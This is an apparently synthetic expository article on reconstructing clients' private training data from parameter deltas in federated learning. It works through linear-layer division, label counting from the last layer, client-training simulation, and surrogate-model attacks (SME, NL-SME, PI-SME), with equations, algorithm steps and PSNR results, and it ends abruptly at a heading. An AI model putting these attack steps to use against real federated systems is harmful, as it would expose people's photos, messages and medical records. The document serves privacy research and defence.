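# Reconstructing training data from parameter deltas sent over many rounds of federated learning

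## What a parameter delta is and why it carries information about the data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders, called clients, such as phones or hospitals. A central server sends the clients the current model. Each client trains it for a while on its own data, then sends back the changed model or just the change. The server averages what it receives and begins another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Everything a person types, including passwords, could help train a language model without leaving the phone.

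On privacy, they argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. They also said the server should throw each update away after applying it. In a footnote, they gave an exception. If the model works on simple word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed.

Later research has mostly extended the point in that footnote to more cases. A client computes its update from private records using a formula the server knows, and in favourable cases the server can work backwards from the update to the records. A server that ignores the advice and keeps the updates from many rounds has more information for doing this.

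### One round in symbols

Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ records, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss, the model's error score, over those records. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, the client computes the gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and takes one step downhill:

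$$w_k = w_t - \eta\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The server then computes the weighted average $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$, where $n$ is the total number of records across all clients in the round.

The client's delta is the difference between where it ended and where it began:

$$\Delta_k = w_k - w_t$$

In FedSGD this is just $-\eta g_k$. The server normally knows $\eta$, because it can assign the learning rate itself, along with the number of passes and mini-batches, as *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) points out. Dividing by $-\eta$ therefore gives it the exact gradient. In the original algorithm the client returns all of $w_k$ and not the difference, but the server has $w_t$ and can subtract. (Some papers subtract the other way round, which flips the sign and nothing else.)

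One gradient step per round makes for a great many rounds, and communication is the expensive part. FedAvg has the client repeat the local step before it reports. The client makes $E$ passes over its data in mini-batches of $B$ records, so it takes $u = E n_k / B$ steps. With 600 records, mini-batches of 50 and 20 passes, that is 240 steps. Let $v_0 = w_t$ be the starting point and let $\mathcal{B}_s$ be the mini-batch at step $s$. Then

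$$v_{s+1} = v_s - \eta \nabla \ell(v_s; \mathcal{B}_s), \qquad \Delta_k = v_u - v_0 = -\eta \sum_{s=0}^{u-1} \nabla \ell(v_s; \mathcal{B}_s)$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss on a mini-batch. The delta is now a sum of gradients, and the server knows the parameters at which the client took only the first of them. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, list what a typical attacking server has: both endpoints, the architecture, the loss, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. It lacks the states in between, the separate gradients and the order of the mini-batches.

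How much summing the local gradients hides about the data depends on how far the model moves during local training. If the steps are tiny, all the gradients are computed at nearly the same parameters, so the delta is close to one large gradient step. If the steps are larger, the sum may point in a different direction from any gradient the server can compute at $w_t$. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, count taking several local steps as a protection in itself.

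The global model changes by the weighted average of the clients' deltas:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$$

This is the global delta, and anyone who holds two successive global models can compute it.

A delta can carry no more information than the raw data, but that limit is high. McMahan and colleagues trained a small image network for handwritten digits with 1,663,370 parameters, so one delta from it is a list of 1,663,370 numbers. Six hundred digit images of 28 by 28 pixels contain only 470,400 pixel values. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues note in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that when a network has fewer parameters than the image has pixels, reconstruction is at least as hard as recovering an image from incomplete data. Even with more parameters than pixels, reconstruction still depends on how non-linear the gradient is and how sensitive it is to small errors. For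 one very common kind of layer, however, reconstruction is easy.

### A linear layer gives back its input

Take a model with three inputs and one output, $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant called the bias. The loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(z - y)^2$, with $y$ the correct answer. By the chain rule, with $e = z - y$ for the error,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e$$

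Suppose the global model is $w = (0.5,\ 0.2,\ 1.0)$ with $b = 0$, and the client's only record is $x = (2, 5, 1)$ with $y = 1$. The model outputs 3, so the error is 2. The weight gradient is $(4, 10, 2)$ and the bias gradient is 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the client sends back a delta of $(-0.04, -0.10, -0.02)$ for the weights and $-0.02$ for the bias. Dividing the weight delta by the bias delta gives exactly $(2, 5, 1)$, the client's private $x$.

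The learning rate cancels in the ratio, so the observer doesn't need it to recover the record. An observer who knows the learning rate can also recover the correct answer, because the change in the bias gives the error, 2, and running the recovered record through $w_t$ gives the prediction, 3, so the answer is $3 - 2 = 1$. Taking more local steps doesn't hide this client's record. A second step has an error of 1.38 and adds another multiple of the same record, so the total change is $(-0.0676, -0.169, -0.0338)$ in the weights and $-0.0338$ in the bias, and the ratio is still $(2, 5, 1)$.

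Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, gave an early warning that gradients can leak data to the server, and Geiping and colleagues credit them with the proof for a single neuron or linear layer. In a fully connected layer, where every input feeds every output, each output neuron has its own error and its own row of weights, so dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the input whenever the bias gradient is not zero. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) states this as a lemma. Geiping and colleagues extended the result to whole networks of fully connected layers, with one record and a condition that rules out zero gradients. *Fidel* (2021) bases its attack on the changes in weights and biases, which are what a delta contains. Without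 the bias, the weight gradient is still a multiple of the input, so a recovered photograph would show the right picture with the wrong contrast, or possibly as a negative.

Now give the client a second record, $(6, 0, 4)$, also with $y = 1$. The model outputs 7 for it, an error of 6. The client averages the two gradients:

| | Error | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
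| First record | 2 | (4, 10, 2) | 2 | (2, 5, 1) |
| Second record | 6 | (36, 0, 24) | 6 | (6, 0, 4) |
| Average, as sent | | (20, 5, 13) | 4 | (5, 1.25, 3.25) |

The ratio is now a weighted average of the two records, one quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second, because each record is weighted in proportion to its error. If the second error had been $-2$, the bias gradients would have cancelled and the ratio's denominator would have been zero.

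That makes recovery harder but doesn't always prevent it. Real layers have hundreds of neurons, and each row of weights holds a different mixture of the same records. Many networks also use neurons that output zero and contribute no gradient unless their input passes a threshold. If only one record in the batch activates a given neuron, the ratio for that neuron is exact again, however large the batch. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, gives this as the condition for exact recovery.

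In text models, averaging does little to hide which words are in a batch. The first layer is usually a table with one row of parameters per word, and words absent from the batch get a gradient of zero, so the non-zero rows identify the words that are present. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, used this to test whether a given person's set of visited places was in another participant's training data. The test detected every set that was in the data. Its positive answers were right 99% of the time with batches of 100 records, but only 62% of the time with batches of 2,000, because a large batch covers so many places that sets not in the data can match by chance.

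Image networks rarely begin with a fully connected layer but often end with one, so the division returns the internal features that reach the last layer instead of the pixels. To recover the pixels, an attacker generally has to search for images whose gradient matches the observed one, a method called gradient inversion.

### Who sees what

So far we have assumed that the observer has one client's delta, but whether anyone does depends on the system. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, classifies threats by where the attacker has access. A client sees the messages the server sends it in the rounds it joins, while the server sees every message sent to it in all rounds. If the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates.

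| Observer | What it sees | What it can work out directly |
|---|---|---|
| Server without secure aggregation | Every participating client's model or delta, in every round | Each client's delta, tied to that client |
| Server with secure aggregation | The sum of the updates in each round | The global delta |
| Fellow client | The global model in the rounds it joins, and its own update | The global delta, and the others' combined update after removing its own share |
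| Eavesdropper | Traffic between the server and a client | The same as the server for that client if the traffic is readable; no parameters if encryption holds |

Of the possible attackers, an eavesdropper matters least in practice. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* (2022) describes an adversary that inspects the raw messages between client and server, but the obvious example of such an adversary is the server itself. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) assumes that up-to-date cryptography protects the connection.

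Encryption does not protect against a fellow client, because the server sends it the global model by design. In the attack by Melis and colleagues, a client saves each global model, subtracts the previous one, and then subtracts its own update, which leaves the sum of the other clients' updates. With only two participants, that sum is the other participant's update.

With more than two, the attacker faces a mixture, and Wilson, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, tested how bad that is. Their attacking client pretends that the global delta came from one large client holding all the images. The pretence is exact when every client takes one local step. Beyond that, the expected error grows in proportion to

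$$\eta^2\, \tau(\tau - 1)\, \frac{K - 1}{N}$$

for $\tau$ local steps, $K$ clients and $N$ images in total. With 16 images per client and three local steps, the attack recovered recognisable pictures from groups of two, four and eight clients, with more noise and false colour as the group grew. The conditions were kind to the attacker. It struck after the first round, when the model had barely trained, and it knew the labels and the total number of images. A few hospitals training a model together might come close to that. A phone that the server picks now and then from millions would not, and it would rarely hold two successive global models anyway.

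All these observers have access to the updates during training, unlike someone who has only the finished model. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post by a UK government body in a series with the US standards institute NIST, treats attacks on trained models as a separate class with separate defences.

### Watching and interfering

An honest-but-curious observer follows the protocol and learns what it can from what it receives. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) gives the usual definition of a malicious party as a server that sends out modified models designed to make the clients' updates leak more.

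The two-record example shows why that is so effective. Mixing protects the records only as long as they activate the same neurons, and a server that writes the model can make them activate different ones. One attack in *The Federation Strikes Back*, "Robbing the Fed", sets up a layer that sorts the images of a batch into bins by a simple quantity such as brightness. If an image is alone in its bin, the server can recover it whole. Geiping and colleagues call reconstruction "near-trivial" when the attacker can change the model this freely, and they excluded such attacks from their own tests. However, Guo and colleagues judge these attacks impractical because clients can easily detect the changes to the model. They consider the honest-but-curious search for matching images the most practical attack, though its results are poorer.

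Clients can also interfere. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a "maliciously curious" client that manipulates its own gradients to infer its peers' data. The line between malicious and honest-but-curious attackers is not always sharp. In one attack by Melis and colleagues, the client trains its local copy of the model on an extra task, such as recognising a property it wants to detect in other people's data, and uploads the result. This pushes the shared model towards separating data with the property from data without it. Melis and colleagues still class this attacker as honest-but-curious, because every message has the proper form and the cryptographic definition does not constrain what a party feeds into its computation.

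### Records, updates and trends

Many rounds of deltas expose a client in three ways, and a defence against one may do little about the others.

The most obvious loss is of the records themselves, such as a photograph, a message or a row in a patient file. Most reconstruction attacks, including that of Xia and colleagues, use a single round. But a client often trains on the same records again after the global model has changed, and the records are then mixed in different proportions. Suppose the client with two records takes its one step at a learning rate of 0.01 and is the only client, so its new model becomes the next global model. The errors fall from 2 and 6 to 1.18 and 4.24, and the ratio shifts from $(5, 1.25, 3.25)$ to about $(5.13, 1.09, 3.35)$. Both points lie on the straight line through the two private records. An observer can find that line from the two ratios, but not from one,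 and still can't tell where on it the records lie.

The second thing an observer may recover is a client's individual update, which secure aggregation was supposed to hide. Reconstruction attacks use this update to recover training data. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports that every attack it tested on handwritten characters recovered fewer images as the number of clients in the average increased. An observer who can extract one client's update from the sums avoids this effect of averaging and also knows which client the data belongs to.

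An attacker can detect trends in the training data without reconstructing any record, but only by comparing deltas over multiple rounds. Melis and colleagues trained a model to detect young adults in photographs. From iteration 500 to iteration 1,500, they fed it batches in which the people pictured together were of the same gender. Using only the updates, the attacker's classifier clearly detected when those pictures started and stopped appearing. In a person's photo collection, such a change could coincide with a trip or a new relationship.

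### How close is a reconstruction?

For images, papers mostly answer with two numbers. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

$M$ is the largest possible pixel value, and the unit is the decibel (dB). A higher value means the two images are closer. At 20 dB the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range, and at 30 dB it is off by about 3%. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical.

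Geiping and colleagues reconstructed one image from a single local step at 19.77 dB and from 100 very small steps at 19.39 dB, which is practically the same quality. Reconstruction failed, at 4.96 dB, after five steps at a learning rate a thousand times larger, although the training itself would have diverged at that rate.

Neither number measures privacy, and PSNR can rank a worse reconstruction above a better one. A sharp reconstruction of a face loses a lot of PSNR if it is shifted a few pixels to the left, though the person would still recognise themselves. On one network, Geiping and colleagues' reconstructions averaged 19.83 dB before training and 13.95 dB after it, yet those from the trained network looked better. Wilson and colleagues mainly used a third measure, LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a trained neural network (lower is closer). LPIPS can also misrank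 images, and it scored their most recognisable reconstructions worse than a rival method's because the recognisable ones were blurry.

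## Reconstructing records from one round's delta

When simple division doesn't recover the pixels, the attacker uses gradient inversion. The attacker fills a batch of images with random noise and computes the gradient it produces on the model the client started from. The attacker then works out how each pixel affects the mismatch between this gradient and the observed one, adjusts all the pixels to reduce it, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. When this works, the noise turns into the client's images.

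### Guessing until the gradients agree

Write $g(w; X, Y)$ for the gradient of the average loss at parameters $w$ on images $X$ with labels $Y$, and $g^*$ for the gradient the attacker observed. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, minimised the squared distance between the two:

$$\min_{\hat X, \hat Y}\ \lVert g(w_t; \hat X, \hat Y) - g^* \rVert^2$$

The hats mark the attacker's guesses. Each update to a guess requires a second derivative, because the attacker needs to know how the gradient changes when a pixel changes, but standard software computes this automatically. Zhu and colleagues recovered images accurate to the pixel and text that matched the original token for token.

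The squared distance depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, and the length has a lot to do with how far training has got, since gradients shrink as a model improves. Geiping and colleagues therefore matched direction only, and added a term that favours smooth images:

$$\min_{\hat X}\ 1 - \frac{\langle g(w_t; \hat X, Y),\, g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(w_t; \hat X, Y) \rVert\, \lVert g^* \rVert} + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(\hat X)$$

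The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the first two terms together come to 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is much higher for noise than for photographs. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the search towards smoother pictures. Rescaling the delta doesn't change the cosine, so an attacker can use the delta without knowing the learning rate.

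*AGIC* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested both objectives on single gradients from untrained networks. For one 32 by 32 colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the squared distance gave 19.9 dB and the cosine version 20.7 dB. For one 224 by 224 photograph, the squared distance gave 11.3 dB and the cosine version 12.8 dB. Both objectives are now mainly of historical interest as attacks on federated learning, but every later method in this line keeps the cosine and changes its inputs.

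### Reading the labels off the last layer

Zhu and colleagues searched for the labels and images together, which made the search harder and spoiled the images when the labels were wrong. Searching for the label turned out to be unnecessary for a single record.

The last layer of a classifier turns the network's internal features $h$ into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct class and $p_k$ otherwise. The gradient for that class's row of weights is the same number times $h$. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first class is correct. The three rows of the gradient are then $-0.8h$, $0.5h$ and $0.3h$. The correct class's row points in the opposite direction from the others. *iDLG*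 (2020) uses this difference to identify the label, then holds the label fixed and searches only for the image.

In a batch, the rows mix many records and the attacker has to settle for counting how many records carry each label. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* sets out a method for this by Geng and colleagues. Let $N$ be the number of records, $S_k$ the sum of the entries in row $k$ of the averaged gradient, and $O$ the typical sum of the features. The number of records with label $k$ is roughly

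$$\lambda_k \approx N \tilde p_k - \frac{N S_k}{\tilde O}$$

The attacker can't see the client's probabilities and features, so it estimates them by running made-up data through the model. The tildes mark these estimates. For example, if three of 50 records belong to a class to which the model gives probability 0.02, the averaged row sums to $(0.02 - 3/50)\,O = -0.04\,O$, and the formula returns $1 + 2 = 3$.

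The probabilities and features change over many local steps. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* estimates them at the client's starting and final parameters, then interpolates between the two for each step the server doesn't see. It adds up the estimated label counts from all the steps and divides by the number of passes over the client's data. With 50 images from CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 100 local steps, this method got about 5 labels wrong. Geng and colleagues' original version, which uses only the starting model, got about 12 wrong.

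### Why many local steps break the match

Dividing the learning rate and the number of steps out of a FedAvg delta gives the average of the client's local gradients:

$$\bar g = -\frac{\Delta}{\eta u} = \frac{1}{u} \sum_{s=0}^{u-1} \nabla \ell(v_s; \mathcal{B}_s)$$

A single-step attack looks for a batch whose gradient at $v_0$ equals $\bar g$. Once the model has moved, the gradient of the client's real images at $v_0$ generally doesn't equal $\bar g$, so some other batch matches best, and a more thorough search only gets closer to that wrong answer. The problem is worse because the mini-batches are hidden from the attacker and the client reshuffles its images for every pass.

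*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* tested reconstruction on small convolutional networks at the start of training, with 100 clients holding 50 images each. The attacker knew the label counts. An image counted as recovered above 19 dB on CIFAR-100 and above 20 dB on FEMNIST, a set of 28 by 28 handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Matching the averaged delta as if it were one gradient recovered 37.7% of the FEMNIST images after 10 local steps but 8.3% after 100. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell from 7.7% to 0.4%.

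### Replaying the client's training

One repair is to put the fake images through everything the real ones went through. The server knows the training settings, so it can run the client's procedure itself. Guo and colleagues call this "strong simulation". The attack in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* goes as follows:

1. Estimate the label counts and deal the labels at random into mini-batches. The attack keeps this split for every pass, since most splits lead to similar parameters by the end of a pass.
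2. Create a separate set of fake images for each pass. Ten passes over 50 images need 500 fakes.
3. Start from the global model and take all $u$ steps on the fakes, which gives a simulated delta.
4. Compare the simulated delta with the real one by their cosine, differentiate back through the entire chain of steps, and adjust every fake.
5. When the search has converged, match up the versions of each image from different passes and average them.

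Separate copies make the search easier, because each pixel then affects the simulation directly at only one step. But the copies ought to show the same 50 pictures, and the attacker doesn't know which fake in one pass corresponds to which in another. The attack gets round this with a penalty that ignores order. Let $\hat X_a$ be all the fakes for pass $a$, and let $q$ be a function that gives the same result however they are arranged, such as the average of all the images. The penalty is

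$$L_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{E^2} \sum_{a=1}^{E} \sum_{b=1}^{E} D\big(q(\hat X_a),\, q(\hat X_b)\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance and $E$ the number of passes. The average image worked best for handwriting. For the colour photographs, the attack first applied random filters to the images and then took the largest value at each pixel.

After 100 local steps, the full attack recovered 65.5% of the FEMNIST images and 58.8% of the CIFAR-100 images. Without the penalty, it recovered 50.6% and 56.4%. When the attacker had to estimate the label counts too, the rates were 48.5% and 46.0%.

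More passes improved the attack, probably because each image contributes to the delta repeatedly. With mini-batches of 5, one pass gave recovery rates of 42.3% on FEMNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-100, far below the rates for ten passes. Extra local training therefore protects data from an attacker who ignores it, but may expose the data to one who can replay it. The improvement has a limit, since recovery fell to 49.5% on FEMNIST and 12.2% on CIFAR-100 with single-image mini-batches, which required 500 steps.

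The replay is also slow. Every adjustment of the pixels means simulating the client's whole local training again.

### One combined batch

Xu and colleagues dropped the simulation. Their attack, AGIC, pretends that the client put all its mini-batches together and took one step:

$$\Delta \approx -\eta \sum_{s} \nabla \ell(w_t; \mathcal{B}_s)$$

Every gradient on the right is evaluated at the starting parameters $w_t$, so the problem reduces to ordinary gradient matching on a larger batch. The order of the mini-batches and the assignment of labels to steps no longer matter. The approximation holds only while the parameters stay close to $w_t$. Xu and colleagues used a local learning rate of 0.0001 and warn against using the method at 0.01.

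With eight local steps, AGIC took 6.7 minutes and simulation took 33.2. The combined batch alone roughly matched simulation in quality, reaching 15.4 dB against 15.5 dB on four CIFAR-100 images with one local step per image. Weighting the layers differently in the cosine raised AGIC's result to 19.1 dB. The weights rise steadily from the first convolutional layer to the last, and AGIC raises them further for layers whose gradients contain many zeros. On a trained network with larger photographs, the weighting barely helped, giving 10.7 dB against 10.5 dB without it. AGIC can also combine deltas from several rounds.

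*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* tested a partial version of the shortcut, which gives some idea of how much the shortcut reduces recovery when the model's weights do change during local training. The attack simulated the passes but treated each one as a single step on all 50 images. On FEMNIST, with ten passes and mini-batches of 5, it still recovered 56.0% of the images. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 8.5%, compared with 58.8% for the full simulation.

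### A stand-in model between the endpoints

If the gradient at the starting parameters is a poor match for the average, the gradient somewhere further along may be a better one. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023) searches for such a place on the straight line between the client's start and end points. It computes the fake batch's gradient at a surrogate model

$$\hat v = \alpha v_0 + (1 - \alpha) v_u, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

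and adjusts $\alpha$ together with the pixels, so that the gradient points the same way as the delta (with its sign reversed). The attack still treats the client's data as one combined batch, but it needs only one gradient per adjustment, however many steps the client took.

A simple case shows when one point can stand in for many. Suppose the loss is a perfect bowl, so that the gradient is a linear function of the parameters, $g(v) = Hv - b$, with a fixed matrix $H$ and vector $b$. Then the average of the gradients at all the visited states is

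$$\frac{1}{u} \sum_s (H v_s - b) = H \bar v - b = g(\bar v)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the states. One gradient, at $\bar v$, reproduces the whole delta exactly. But $\bar v$ lies on the line between the endpoints only if the client's path is straight enough, and real losses are not perfect bowls.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-Aware Information Matching for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, the later title of the NL-SME paper, dealt with the curved path. They replaced the line with a quadratic Bézier curve, which runs from one endpoint to the other while a control point $P$ pulls it sideways:

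$$\hat v(t) = (1-t)^2 v_0 + 2(1-t)t\,P + t^2 v_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The attack adjusts $P$, the position $t$ and the pixels together. If $P$ is the midpoint of $v_0$ and $v_u$, the curve is the straight line again.

Xia and colleagues justify the change with a bound. If an attacker imitates the hidden states $v_s$ by guesses $\tilde v_s$, and the gradient on the private batch changes by at most $L$ for each unit of movement in the parameters, then the imitated delta $\tilde\Delta$ satisfies

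$$\lVert \Delta - \tilde\Delta \rVert \le \eta L \sum_{s=0}^{u-1} \lVert v_s - \tilde v_s \rVert$$

Guesses close to the true states therefore guarantee a close match. But a poor path may also happen to produce a delta that matches closely, and a close match doesn't guarantee the right images.

The control point $P$ also gives the search many more variables to adjust. Besides the pixels, SME adjusts one number, while NL-SME adjusts one per model parameter, plus one more. Xia and colleagues constrain $P$ by penalizing its squared distance from the midpoint, and the attack depends on this penalty. In a revised version of the method, reconstructions reached 26.1 dB with a well-chosen penalty but 20.8 dB without one, which was worse than the 21.5 dB reached with a straight line.

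The earlier version of NL-SME also had an adjustable vector $d$ that rescaled each component of the fake gradient before the comparison. This was meant to give less weight to unreliable components, but it caused a problem with measuring the match.

### Averaging over the path

SME and the original NL-SME both evaluate the gradient at one point. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, object that there may be no point on the client's path where the gradient is parallel to the average gradient. The mean value theorem guarantees that a continuous scalar function of one variable equals its average at some point, but the components of a vector-valued function may reach their averages at different points.

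A client that takes four steps with gradients $(1, 0, 1)$, $(0, 1, 1)$, $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, -1, 1)$ follows a spiral path. The average gradient is $(0, 0, 1)$. Each individual gradient is 45 degrees away from the average, a cosine loss of 0.29, and filling in the points between the steps doesn't help. But averaging two gradients from opposite sides of the spiral gives $(0, 0, 1)$ exactly. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* gives a similar spiral as a case where no point on the straight line works.

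The objection is weaker against NL-SME than Ghosh and Bhattacharya suggest. The theorem concerns points on the client's path, but NL-SME's control point can move the surrogate off that path. In the bowl-shaped case above, the ideal point is usually off the path. However, nothing guarantees that a suitable point exists in general, or that the search will find one while the penalty keeps the control point near the midpoint.

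Their own attack, PI-SME, approximates the average gradient along the whole Bézier curve:

$$\int_0^1 g(\hat v(t); \hat X, Y)\, dt \;\approx\; G = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, g(\hat v(t_i); \hat X, Y)$$

The positions $t_i$ and weights $c_i$ come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method for estimating an integral from few evaluations. With $m$ points, it is exact for any polynomial up to degree $2m - 1$. For two points, the positions are about 0.211 and 0.789, and the weights are equal. These two points give the exact average of $t^2$ between 0 and 1, which is one third, whereas the midpoint alone gives one quarter.

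The algorithm needs the start and end models and the labels, which the attacker recovers from the last layer and then leaves alone. It begins with noise for $\hat X$, the midpoint for $P$ and all ones for $d$. It then repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. Compute the surrogate parameters $\hat v(t_i)$ at each of the $m$ positions on the current curve.
2. Compute the fake batch's gradient at each of them.
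3. Form the weighted average $G$.
4. Evaluate the objective

$$1 - \cos(d \odot G,\, -\Delta) + \lambda_{\text{tv}} \mathrm{TV}(\hat X) + \lambda_p \left\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_0 + v_u) \right\rVert^2 + \lambda_d \lVert d - \mathbf{1} \rVert^2$$

5. Adjust $\hat X$, $P$ and $d$ together to lower it, using the Adam optimiser.

The symbol $\odot$ means componentwise multiplication, and the last term pulls $d$ back towards all ones. Ghosh and Bhattacharya used seven positions, so each round of adjustment requires seven gradients, while SME requires one.

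The attack was tested on networks with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The table gives the resulting PSNR figures in decibels. DGGI is an attack that uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to keep its guesses looking like real pictures.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | FEMNIST, 100 steps | FEMNIST, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
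| Single-step cosine matching | 15.0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| DGGI | 19.9 | 18.6 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| SME | 21.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| NL-SME | 25.8 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| PI-SME | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

On CIFAR-100 with 250 steps, the typical pixel error falls from about 24% of the full range with single-step matching to about 7% with PI-SME. Xia and colleagues consider pictures visibly corrupted below 18 dB. By that standard, all the surrogate attacks succeed here, though SME does so only narrowly.

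The largest improvement in the table comes from using any surrogate instead of single-step matching. The gap between NL-SME and PI-SME is harder to judge. At 100 steps on CIFAR-100, it is under 1 dB. The spreads that Ghosh and Bhattacharya report for the rival methods match those in an earlier version of Xia and colleagues' paper to four decimal places, even where the averages differ, so they can't be used to judge whether such a small gap is more than chance. The gap of about 3 dB at 250 steps is more convincing.

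The revised version of NL-SME also averages gradients, taking them at two states on either side of a movable centre. The states are initially spaced as in the two-point Gauss–Legendre rule, so the method starts out very close to two-point PI-SME. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 26.1 dB at 100 steps and 23.9 dB at 250. The latter is higher than PI-SME's 23.2 dB, but nobody has compared the two methods in the same experiment.

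The revision also has the cleanest evidence that averaging helps. With the same total of 2,000 gradient evaluations, two states gave 26.1 dB and one gave 25.0 dB. Using more than two states seems to add little. At 100 steps, PI-SME scored 26.5 dB with three states and 26.7 dB with twelve. At 250 steps, it scored 23.0 dB with three and 23.4 dB with twelve.

### A test with the true path

Ghosh and Bhattacharya also tested the idea without reconstructing anything. Using one CIFAR-100 client's real images and all its true intermediate states, they measured how closely the gradient at any single state could match the direction of the average. The best state had a cosine loss of 0.0242 with 100 steps and 0.0446 with 250. Averaging over two positions on a fitted Bézier curve reduced these to 0.0079 and 0.0136. A third position helped slightly more, after which the loss levelled off.

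The best single state was 44% of the way along the path at 100 steps and 71% at 250, so an attacker has to search for its position, as SME does with $\alpha$.

The comparison is biased towards the average, however. Ghosh and Bhattacharya fitted the curve's control point, which has as many adjustable numbers as the model, to the direction they were trying to match, but they didn't fit the single state. Some of the threefold improvement may come from this extra freedom rather than from the averaging. A fairer test would let the single state move off the path too. The result for the true path involved no fitting, and it confirms that even the real images leave a mismatch when an attacker evaluates them at only one of the client's states.

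### Batches with few classes

All three surrogate attacks get worse when the client's images come from fewer classes. Ghosh and Bhattacharya cut the number of CIFAR-100 classes in the batch from 100 to 10. PI-SME degraded the least, and its lead over NL-SME grew from about 0.8 to about 4.2 dB.

For each record, the gradients of the loss with respect to the class scores add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities sum to one and so do the entries of the correct label. With $k$ images and $C$ classes, the last layer's gradient therefore contains at most $\min(k, C-1)$ independent directions. For fifty images and ten classes, the maximum is nine.

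That can only be part of the explanation, because the limit depends on how many classes the network can output, not how many are present in the batch, and it doesn't cover the earlier layers. Ghosh and Bhattacharya leave the sharp fall unexplained. A finding by Guo and colleagues suggests another cause. Images with the same label produce similar gradients, so when a batch contains many of them, the summed gradient holds less information for telling them apart. This might give some accidental protection to a phone whose owner mostly photographs one kind of thing, though the label would be easy to recover.

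### A better match can mean a worse picture

The matching loss is the natural measure of progress for attackers, who don't have the original images to compare with, but it is unreliable. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya raised NL-SME's iterations from 1,000 to 7,000 on CIFAR-100 with 250 local steps, the loss kept falling, but reconstruction quality also fell, from 20.2 dB to 19.3 dB.

The rescaling vector $d$ was largely responsible, because it can align the fake gradient with the delta without improving the images. Ghosh and Bhattacharya recomputed the loss with $d$ set to all ones and found that it rose from 0.0147 to 0.0233 over the same run. PI-SME also uses $d$, so low losses for either method are not comparable with those for SME, which does not. The revised NL-SME compares the raw gradients.

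Removing $d$ doesn't make the loss reliable, though. Even the higher figure of 0.0233 is well below 0.0446, the lowest loss that real images achieved at any single state in the path test. That test covered only one client, and NL-SME can choose a state off the path, but fake images do seem able to fit a delta better than the real ones. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* similarly reports that the simulation attack reached a lower loss than SME but produced worse images.

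The ranking of the attacks can also depend on the measure of image quality. Xia and colleagues compared six attacks on a FEMNIST client at several stages of training, with 50 local steps at each stage. NL-SME led on every measure up to the tenth round. After 20 rounds, the older simulation attack had better PSNR and SSIM, while NL-SME still had better LPIPS.

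## Combining several rounds to reconstruct the same records

In the path test, fake images seemed able to fit one delta better than the client's real images did. Finding fake images that fit ten deltas at once is harder, if the client computed all ten from the same private images, starting from a different global model each time. A server without secure aggregation receives those deltas anyway, so it only has to store them.

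### Counting equations and unknowns

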